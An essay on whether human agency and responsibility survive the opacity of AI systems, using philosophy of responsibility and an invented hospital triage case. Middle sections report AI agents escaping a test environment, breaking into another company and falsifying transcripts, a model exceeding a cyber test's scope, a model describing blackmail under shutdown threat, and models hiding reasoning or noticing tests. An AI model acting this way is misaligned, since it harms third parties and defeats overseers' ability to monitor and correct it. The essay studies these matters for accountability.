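# Whether AI development can preserve human agency and responsibility given the opacity of AI systems

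## The claim, the parties and the kinds of responsibility

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of their behaviour from data. Programmers write the code that runs the training, but they do not specify rule by rule what the finished system will do, and no one can fully explain or predict its outputs. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use such systems in decisions about people. When one of those decisions goes badly, everyone involved may be able to plausibly place the fault elsewhere. The staff can say that they followed the software, the software firm can say that it relied on another company's model, and that company can say that it never considered this use.

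Many people hold that AI development must preserve human agency and human responsibility. This requires that people continue to decide what AI systems are for, how to make them and when to stop, and that people answer for the results. Either requirement can be met without the other, so evidence that people still choose does not show that anyone will answer for the results. A company may pay for a harm that none of its staff chose or could have prevented, and a team may choose freely at every step but leave no record from which an outsider could work out who chose what.

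A recent and prominent statement of the claim comes from the Catholic Church, in the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is a teaching letter from a pope, and the subject of this one is the safeguarding of the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the condition of industrial workers. In paragraph 98 he calls AI systems "cultivated" rather than "built". In paragraph 105 he asks for a definition of responsibility at every stage, while granting that opacity makes responsibility harder to assign. (Opacity is the state of a system whose workings some person cannot know or understand. It is always opacity to someone, about something.)

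The two paragraphs are slightly in tension. People hold builders responsible partly because builders follow a plan, and after a collapse an investigator can check that plan for the error. A grower has no such plan, but still chooses the seed and the ground, and can check what is coming up or neglect to. So the metaphor of cultivation does not settle whether AI developers are responsible for less than builders are, or only for different things.

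### Who takes part in making and using an AI system

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of building a system into sourcing data, pretraining a model, post-training it, and integrating it into a larger AI system. A model is, in effect, a very large collection of numbers. To pretrain a language model, a developer runs a program that presents passages of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the numbers reflect a great deal about language and the world the text describes, including the text's mistakes. Post-training adjusts the numbers further using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, or records from a specialist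 field. Someone then builds the model into a product with a screen to type into, standing instructions, connections to databases, and rules for handling the output.

These steps often overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People do much of the early work. Developers and data workers collect, clean and standardise the raw material, and people label examples by hand. Teams also build filters to remove harmful content and duplicates, or to make the data more representative of different topics and sources.

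*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the curation of pretraining data as a hard problem because nobody can read everything in a dataset the size of the web. It also records that researchers have found that the way developers curate these data greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do. Oversight is therefore weak at a stage that has large effects on the system, which makes it harder to say who was in charge of what.

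It helps to distinguish six roles. Data providers supply, license, label or unknowingly contribute the data; they include firms that sell medical records and people whose old forum posts ended up in a training set. The model developer trains a model, and the product developer, often a different company, builds a product on it. The deployer is the organisation that adopts the system for its own work or service. The user is the person who works with it directly, usually one of the deployer's employees. The affected person is the subject of the decision and may never learn that an AI system was involved. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as a laboratory does when it trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it.

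The list does not include the AI system itself. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the ways accountability for AI fails, gives "moral incapacity" as one cause, meaning that an AI agent cannot understand, experience or internalise consequences, so a process that tries to hold it to account remains incomplete. Another cause is displacement, in which companies use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to deflect blame onto other companies, end users or the system. Some of the parties therefore draft documents that later help to determine who is responsible.

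### The triage case

An invented example illustrates the roles. A laboratory trains a general-purpose model. A software firm builds a triage tool on that model to sort patients by urgency, and tunes it on patient records licensed from a data company. The records under-report the atypical symptoms that some women have during a heart attack, such as nausea and exhaustion without strong chest pain. A hospital buys the tool for its emergency department. A woman arrives with these symptoms, and the tool rates her case not urgent. The nurse on duty follows the rating, the hospital sends the woman home, and she dies of a heart attack.

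The data company and the earlier patients whose records it licensed are data providers here, though the patients do not know it. The laboratory is the model developer, and the software firm is the product developer. The hospital is the deployer, the nurse is the user, and the woman who died is the affected person.

These facts don't establish whether the data company knew about the hole in its records, whether the firm ever checked the tool's performance on women separately, what the hospital told its nurses about the tool's limits, or how many other patients were waiting that night. Any of these details could change a verdict. But even if we knew them all, "Who is responsible for her death?" would have no single answer, because it combines at least five questions: who deserves blame, who owes her family an explanation, who must answer to the public, whose job it was to prevent this death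 and whose job it is now to prevent the next such death, and who must pay.

### Agency, control and knowledge

All five presuppose someone who can act. Agency is the capacity to choose and act for reasons, and to change course when the reasons change. One of the most influential accounts of what this takes is John Martin Fischer's, part of which he developed with Mark Ravizza. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) calls the control that moral responsibility requires "guidance control" and sets two conditions for it. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that the person can recognise reasons, some of them moral, and would choose and act differently in a range of situations that offered good reason to do so. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out hypnosis, brainwashing and secret stimulation of the brain.

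In Fischer's best-known illustration, a driver wants to turn right, signals, and steers carefully to the right. Unknown to the driver, the steering has a fault that would have sent the car to the right even if the driver had tried to go another way. The driver never tries, and the fault plays no part in what happens. Fischer concludes that the driver guides the car even though the driver could not have made it go left. He calls the power to bring about a different outcome "regulative control" and denies that responsibility requires it.

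Some philosophers object that the driver could at least have decided or tried to turn left, and that this remaining freedom makes the driver responsible. Fischer answers with examples that Harry Frankfurt devised, in which a hidden intervener would alter a person's brain at the first inclination to choose otherwise, but never has to. He argues that the person has little real freedom in such a case, and that what remains is too slight to support responsibility. This long-running dispute is unresolved. If Fischer is right, "it would have happened anyway" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. A manager who says that a rival would have released the same product has not yet shown that her own decision was unresponsive to reasons or was not hers.

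Having agency in general does not make a person blameworthy for a particular harm. Timpe (2018) observes in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that most theories of moral responsibility set two further conditions. The control condition is that the person had suitable control over the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person knew the relevant facts, or could and should have known them.

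The pair goes back to Aristotle. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he treats an action as involuntary if it happens by force or because of ignorance. An action is forced if its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. Ignorance makes an action involuntary only if it concerns the particulars: what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument and to what end. For example, someone might give a person a drink of medicine to save him and kill him instead. Ignorance of a general rule that everyone ought to know is no excuse. A person who feels no regret at what he did through ignorance has not acted involuntarily, in Aristotle's terms.

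Ignorance also does not excuse people who brought it on themselves. Later in the same book, in the translation that *The Complete Aristotle* prints, Aristotle remarks that lawmakers punish people for ignorance that comes from carelessness, because they assume the careless had the power to take care. The modern knowledge condition likewise covers what a person "could and should have known". Historians dispute how far the resemblance goes. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists scholars who doubt that Aristotle was discussing moral responsibility in the present-day sense, while agreeing that his division between control and knowledge remains influential.

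What exactly must a person know? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) works through an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. Four kinds of awareness seem relevant to whether John deserves blame:

- awareness of what he is doing, which he lacks if he takes the button for a light switch
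- awareness of what makes the act wrong, or simply that it is wrong
- awareness of the possible consequences
- awareness that he could do something else instead (some philosophers deny that blame requires this one)

The third kind is the most difficult to apply to AI. Some philosophers think that John must have foreseen, or been reasonably able to foresee, the specific sort of event that occurred, a broken arm. Others think it is enough that he could have foreseen someone getting hurt. A developer who releases a triage tool may know that it will fail on somebody but have no idea that it will fail on a woman with nausea and no chest pain. The developer has some basis for an excuse under the stricter view, but very little under the looser one. The looser view seems closer to how people ordinarily judge risky work, but without a standard for how much care was due, it would condemn anyone who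 makes anything dangerous.

John's mistake about the button may also be his own fault, for example if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored the warning sign above the button. Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later a "benighting act". Most philosophers accept that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse a person, and they base the blame for the later harm on the earlier choice, an approach called tracing. In the triage case, a product developer who licensed the records without opening the data company's notes on them might be blamed in this way.

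Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions for responsibility, but a minority count knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The disagreement matters for opaque systems because, if knowledge is part of control, a person who cannot understand a system thereby has less control over it, however many switches and overrides its designers have provided.

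### Four kinds of responsibility, and liability

The two conditions apply to blame, which is only part of what people mean by "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of the word: responsibility that comes with a role, causal responsibility (as when a storm is responsible for a flood), the mental capacity to answer for one's acts, and liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) draw on Hart and later writers in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* to distinguish four kinds of responsibility that matter most for AI, and they describe a gap in each.

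A responsibility gap is a case in which it seems that someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes it as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that the leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions demand. Harm alone does not create a gap. If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, the owner may want someone to blame, but nobody seriously thinks that someone ought to be responsible.

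A person is culpable for a wrong when they deserve blame for it because of what they intended, knew or controlled. A culpability gap arises when AI makes outcomes so hard to predict and control that people who contributed to a harm have a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car that crashes. Those who contributed may include the driver, the car maker, separate suppliers of the digital systems and the machine learning, other drivers whose trips became training data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The car's behaviour may also change as new data come in. Perhaps none of these people could individually have foreseen or prevented the crash, even though it was avoidable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines make such cases inescapable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think he was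 wrong to treat the problem as new, since bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machine learning.

They also explain why this matters. People who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and people angry about a wrong lose the proper target for their anger and may turn on a scapegoat. In the triage case, the question of culpability is whether anyone, from the data company to the nurse, did wrong without an excuse.

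Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who may ask and judge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call its everyday form moral accountability. It covers the "why" questions people ask each other, often with no thought of blame, such as why someone was late or turned down a job. People want to be able to answer these questions because doing so is part of understanding their own lives and living with others. A gap in moral accountability appears when people can no longer make sense of actions they took part in. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis, because the doctor cannot see how the system separates positive from negative cases and, to an important extent, neither can its designers.

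Secrecy also makes AI systems opaque. Companies keep designs and data to themselves to guard against rivals and hold on to customers, so outsiders may be unable to understand a system that its engineers could explain. The nurse in the triage case can truthfully tell the family that the tool rated the patient as not urgent, but the family wants to know why it did and why she trusted it. She may well be able to answer the second question. She may be unable to answer the first, either because nobody knows or because the people who do know work for another company.

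The duty to explain is stricter for people who hold a public function. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, describes public accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and defend their conduct to a forum, which can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. AI disrupts this relationship by shifting who has discretion. In older public agencies, case managers met citizens and had real latitude over decisions. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that latitude passes to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data, who work mostly out of public sight. Agencies often buy this work from private firms, which do not answer to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some US states used to allocate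 welfare benefits.

An emergency department arguably serves a public function whoever owns it, so the triage case raises this question too. A health authority or a coroner might summon the hospital's managers. They could describe how they bought the tool, but they would have to refer questions about how it works to the software firm, which might refer them to the laboratory.

Blame, moral accountability and public accountability all concern something that has already happened, whereas active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and serve good ends. A gap in active responsibility arises when people fail to see that duty or fail to live up to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe both failures. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that it is not her job to reduce her products' effects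 on privacy or political freedom. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know exactly what international law requires of them but break it because they lack the technical training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. The manager needs to learn that she has an obligation, but telling the soldiers about theirs would not help, because they already know it.

The first failure in the triage case may have been one of active responsibility. Someone had to think of checking whether the records covered women's symptoms properly. In good faith, the data company could regard this as the firm's job, the firm could assume that a licensed dataset was sound, and the hospital could suppose that a product on the market had passed such a check. The duty to check continues after the patient's death because the tool is still in use.

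The four-part distinction is still used. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) applies it to software built on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), where people hand tasks to a model and the division of human roles becomes hard to reconstruct. Da Silva objects that the four problems have different causes and call for different remedies, so giving them a common label invites confusion. Better explanations might improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap, for instance when the victims want redress. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci grant that the kinds are distinct but stress that they interact, and that work on one gap often requires attention to another. Both points seem right. An inquiry that gets an explanation from the software firm may be the only way to find out whether anyone there was culpable, and it may equally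 find that no one was. Da Silva's objection is a reason to avoid speaking loosely of "the" responsibility gap, but not a reason to drop the distinctions, since the objection depends on them.

The fifth matter, liability, is the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it, with or without moral blame. A legislature can assign it to whoever is best placed to pay or insure, even if that party took every reasonable precaution. Lawmakers can therefore close a gap in liability by rewriting a statute, but they cannot make a blameless person blameworthy that way. If a court ordered the software firm to compensate the dead woman's family, the payment would not show that anyone at the firm deserved blame. It may come with a confidential settlement that keeps the family from ever learning why the tool rated her as it did. Somebody would also still have to correct the records before the next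 patient with the same symptoms comes in.

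## What is opaque about an AI system, and to whom

The family in the triage case may never learn why the tool rated the woman not urgent. The software firm may know the reason and refuse to give it, or it may hand over technical files that the family cannot follow. Or perhaps nobody at the firm or at the laboratory that trained the underlying model knows the reason. A court order could overcome a refusal, and an expert could explain the files, but neither would help much if nobody knows the reason.

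### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and complexity that even experts cannot understand. Each makes a system opaque to different people, and people could choose to remove only some of these sources.

Secrecy hides information from everyone except the people who hold it, and they can disclose it whenever they choose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers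 move faster. That may be a good reason, but Anthropic still chose to withhold the evidence. Disclosure would not have resolved everything, since METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it.

Companies could disclose much of what outsiders want to know about AI products. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) lists the standing instructions a company gives its model, the data it trained the model on, the criteria it used to assess those data, and the ways it alters text entering or leaving the model. He distinguishes transparency about these design decisions from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the triage case, the firm could disclose its instructions to the model, the source of its patient records, and the score that separates urgent from non-urgent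 cases.

The nurse and the family lack the expertise to understand the system, and people inside the firm may lack it too. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that engineers and managers do not necessarily understand what the data scientists did before them, and that developers sometimes work on old code whose writers no one can trace. People can remove this kind of opacity, but seldom alone. A hospital can hire someone who reads validation studies, whereas a bereaved family mostly depends on others for an explanation.

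An AI system can be opaque because it is complex, and disclosure and training do not remove this kind of opacity. In older AI systems, experts programmed a decision tree that anyone with the right background could follow from question to answer. Coeckelbergh writes that the developers of a neural network know in general how it works, but not how it arrived at a particular decision about a particular person. A firm that uses a neural network to assess patients still chose that complexity, because it could have built a simple points score for chest pain, age and blood pressure. The score might have been less accurate, and the firm may have been right to prefer the neural network.

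The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to what they want to know. He called it essentially opaque if human nature, or the nature of whatever being is trying to understand it, makes such complete knowledge impossible. By the weaker definition, almost any complicated machine is opaque to almost everyone, so we can infer little about who is responsible for a system just from its being opaque.

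Which part of the system a person fails to understand also matters. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel separates knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run. An engineer might know what the triage software is meant to do but miss a fault in the code that cuts off long notes before the model receives them. She might find that fault and still be unable to say what happened on the night the woman died, because nobody kept the input or recorded which version was running. Opacity about the run is usually easy to prevent, since the firm can keep logs. With a learned model, the algorithm is the hard part to understand. Engineers know the procedure that trained the model and can print out every number in it, but they cannot state the rule those numbers implement.

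How much people need to know about an AI system depends on what they have to judge. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, observe that users and regulators may need different information even when both are asking whether a system is trustworthy. They also describe a form of opacity that concerns the user rather than the system's workings. Heavy use can change a person's abilities without the person noticing, as satellite navigation may change how people find their way. A nurse who has followed a triage tool for two years may not know how much of her skill in spotting unusual cases she has lost. A tool that fits smoothly into her routine also draws attention away from itself, giving her less reason to wonder about it. Andrada and colleagues call this transparency-in-use, and it works against the kind of transparency that invites people to examine how a system works.

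### Why this output, what next, and how often

When people say that no one understands an AI system, they may mean that no one knows why it produced a particular output, what it will do next, or how often it errs. People learn each of these in a different way.

Knowing why the tool gave a rating is a matter of degree. If the firm kept the woman's record, an engineer can run the tool again with one detail changed. Suppose adding chest pain changes the rating to urgent, but changing the patient's sex has no effect. The engineer then knows something about what made the difference, but not how the numbers inside the model produced it. Predicting what the tool will do next is harder in one respect, because engineers can test only the cases they think of. Language models also often generate words partly at random, so the same case may get different answers.

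Knowing how often the tool errs requires neither of these, only counting. Take some invented figures. The firm tests the tool on 1,000 patients who turned out to have had heart attacks. Of the 900 with chest pain, the tool rates 18 not urgent, or 2 per cent. Of the 100 with atypical symptoms, it rates 40 not urgent, or 40 per cent. The firm can truthfully advertise a miss rate of 5.8 per cent (58 patients in 1,000), and that figure would badly mislead a nurse with a nauseous, exhausted patient in front of her. Nobody has to look inside the model to discover the 40 per cent. Somebody does have to think of counting the two groups separately, and to find enough patients. Had the firm tested only ten atypical patients and seen four misses, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent, using the conventional 95 per cent interval. With 40 misses in 100, the range narrows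 to about 31 to 50. (The firm would also need the rate of false alarms, since a tool that rates everyone urgent never misses anybody.)

The parties to the triage case stand in very different positions:

| Party | Why the tool gave this rating | What it will do with the next unusual patient | How often it misses heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Could investigate the model's internals if it had the case | Cannot foresee it, especially in a use it never tested | Does not know unless it tests triage or the firm shares results |
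| Software firm | Can rerun the case with changed symptoms | Can predict only for patients like those it tested | Can measure it, overall and by group |
| Data company | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know, but may know which symptoms its records under-report |
| Hospital | Does not know | Can guess from past cases | Can count, if it follows up the patients it sends home |
| Nurse | Does not know | Can guess from experience | Knows only if someone tells her |
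| The woman and her family | Do not know, and may be unaware of the tool | Do not know | Do not know |

The software firm could therefore have known that its tool missed 40 per cent of such patients without knowing how the model weighs nausea. The next section discusses whether that knowledge is enough for blame. The hospital is less able to detect these misses than it seems, because a patient who goes home and dies elsewhere may never appear in its figures.

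A real case shows that an AI system's failures can be counted before they are explained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 35 if the runs were independent. The institute published its report in August, and Anthropic published its investigation of the causes in October. The rate holds only for the conditions of the test, in which the model had internet access and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Likewise, a miss rate measured on the firm's test patients may not hold in another town's emergency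 department.

Counting failures is also inadequate when the harm is rare and very large. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can conclude, at the same 95 per cent level, only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After three hundred trials without a failure, the true rate could still be close to one in a hundred. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million realistic trials without a failure. The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, warns that models' awareness of being tested may weaken the results. For harms like these, people need some insight into why a system acts as it does.

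### What written reasoning and interpretability reveal

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a person or another program can read it. An incident in July 2026 showed both its value and its limits. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitoring of written reasoning it deployed only after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

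Investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to alter or delete those transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the ones it evaluated contained successful falsifications. These were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. It also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Henry concludes that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal workings during the incident. Some of the opacity in this case came from things people had not switched on or kept available.

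Models can also leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So written reasoning, the easiest way to see how a model works through a problem, may reveal less as models improve.

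Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into sentences. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first takes an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference between *h* and *ĥ*, which favours descriptions that contain information about *h*.

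The team used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It turned up cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but this did not appear in its output, and the researchers checked these findings by other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, meaning trained to act against its developers' intentions. Agents with the tool outperformed those without it. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A fluent description of an activation could therefore mix correct information with invention, so the findings need independent checks.

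Other results suggest that much of a model's processing remains out of view. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models keep a small set of internal representations available for report and flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The paper's technique identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. If the triage tool gives nausea too little weight in its automatic processing, the technique may miss the error.

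Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025, in a passage quoted by Henry, that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long stretches in complex settings. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has also shifted its main aim over the past year, from fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks to work that can help with safety soon, such as catching misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and finding the causes of incidents. In late 2026, a well-equipped developer can often partly explain why a model did something, usually after the event and with access to its internals. A hospital that rents a product built on someone else's model generally has no such access.

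### How METR judged Anthropic's risk report

The most consequential judgements about opaque systems concern harms too severe to measure by letting them happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Its stated limitations include that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, and may be aware of being tested more often. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

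Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

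The reviewers agreed mostly because of limits on what the model could do. People can test a model's abilities from the outside, at least if it does not hide them, but it is much harder to establish what a model is disposed to do without understanding it. This support weakens as models become more capable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities when it judged that hidden misaligned reasoning was possible but unlikely in earlier Claude models. In November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

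Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. The public therefore has to rely on judgements whose grounds it cannot inspect. The models' complexity makes them opaque to Anthropic, which also keeps much of its reasoning about them secret from the public.

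### Whether opacity removes responsibility

The opacity of an AI system does not by itself show that no one is responsible for its output. Blame requires knowledge, and no one knows how an opaque system reached its output, but this rules out blame only if blame requires that particular knowledge. There are strong reasons to doubt that it does.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanism no one knew. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before research in the 1970s explained how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium is nonetheless responsible for doing it well. She knows from trials how often it helps and what harm it can do, and she orders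 blood tests because an effective dose is close to a toxic one. London concludes that careful evidence of accuracy matters more for medical AI than an explanation of how it works.

The comparison is persuasive on the main point, but applying it requires a lot of work from the people who use AI. Lithium does not change from year to year, but a firm may update its triage tool every month, and the evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one. Knowing how a treatment works also helps people predict where it will fail. An engineer who knew that the tool relied heavily on chest pain could have predicted, before any patient was harmed, that it would handle the woman's symptoms poorly. London's argument therefore fits best where someone keeps measuring the tool's errors, on the hospital's own patients and in the groups whose illnesses it is most likely to miss.

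Human minds are opaque too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that we do not understand a person's brain neuron by neuron, yet we know that the person can follow rules and be asked for reasons. Gurnee and colleagues note that people have access to little of their own brain's activity. If hidden mechanisms ruled out responsibility, the nurse could not be responsible for her own decisions, let alone the tool's. But people hold her responsible because she can give reasons, take criticism and change her ways. The tool cannot be blamed, so a person has to answer for it when it goes wrong. The comparison with brains shows that this does not require a neuron-by-neuron account, but it leaves open whether the people around the tool know enough to answer for it.

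Salvaggio quotes Altman's remark and partly agrees with it. He says the problem is that people outside the industry do not know which rules the systems follow, and he calls that a policy decision. He accepts that developers do not understand the inner workings of their networks, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said publicly. But he objects to extending the term "black box" from this real ignorance to things that companies know perfectly well. The criticism fits some recent events. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous chemical and biological content. Such a lapse seems to call for better checking of safeguards more than for a theory of neural networks.

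Salvaggio is less convincing when he plays down what remains unknown. He discusses a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office scenario with a threat of shutdown and compromising emails about an engineer. In 84 per cent of the resulting texts, the model described blackmail. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising because a model produces text that suits the scenario. That may be true, but a story about a dignified farewell would also have suited it, and the testers had to run the scenario many times to learn how often blackmail would appear. Andrada and colleagues are more careful. They accept that designers may be unsure how a system produces its outputs, but hold that designers must still disclose what would help to explain them.

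All of these arguments concern what developers and users need to know to act responsibly. Coeckelbergh takes the knowledge condition to cover the tools a person uses, as Aristotle's list of particulars does, so a judge who relies on an unexplained risk score does not, in one sense, know what she is doing. But he also argues that decision-makers must explain themselves because they are accountable to the people their decisions affect. That accountability does not depend on the system's error rate. A prisoner given a longer sentence because of a very accurate score can still ask the judge for her reasons, and telling him that the system is usually right would be at best part of an answer.

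For Coeckelbergh, the duty to explain means telling people what they want and need to know, as people do when they explain their own conduct. It does not require a complete account of the network, which would be impossible to give. He wants human beings to do the explaining, with systems transparent enough to support them, and he recommends asking affected people what kind of explanation they need. Where decisions come so fast and in such volume that no one can ask why in time, he thinks society should reconsider whether to automate them to that degree.

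In the triage case, the hospital may never be able to tell the family exactly how the woman's record led to the rating. It could still tell them what part the tool played, what the firm had said about its limits, why the nurse followed it, and how many other patients with the same symptoms had been sent home based on its rating. The family might care most whether anyone had tested the tool on women, and the firm can answer that from its files.

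## The argument that no one can be blamed

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn cause some harms for which it would be unjust to blame anybody. For example, an engineer may know how often an AI system fails without knowing why it failed a particular patient. In Matthias's view, knowing the failure rate is not enough to make her, or anyone else, blameworthy for the patient's death. Philosophers have attacked and defended the argument ever since.

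### The elevator and the cancer test

Matthias starts from how people usually divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer said it would, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. The operating manual marks the boundary, because it describes what the machine will do, which makes it possible for the operator to control it. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects candles to explode.

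Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that works out its own behaviour from data. The argument that follows from this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if the person had suitable control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular acts.
3. The machine is not something that anyone can sensibly blame.
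4. So when such an act causes harm, there may be no one whom it is fair to blame.

In one of Matthias's examples, an office tower has elevators that learn from the building's traffic. One day an executive waits half an hour for an elevator on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the system will approach the shortest possible waiting times overall. But the system had changed its own settings since the sale, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

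Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy person who gets a false diagnosis may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame, since she made the best trade-off she could and everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. An expert could not check each result, because the program is meant for places with no experienced pathologist.

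The elevator example supports the argument better than the cancer program does. The elevator's manufacturer has an excuse, since it did not foresee the wait and could not stop it. The cancer program's designer foresaw false alarms and chose to allow more of them. If she is blameless, it is because she chose well, and a worse choice with the same program could have been blameworthy. So her case doesn't show that people who make learning machines lose control over them.

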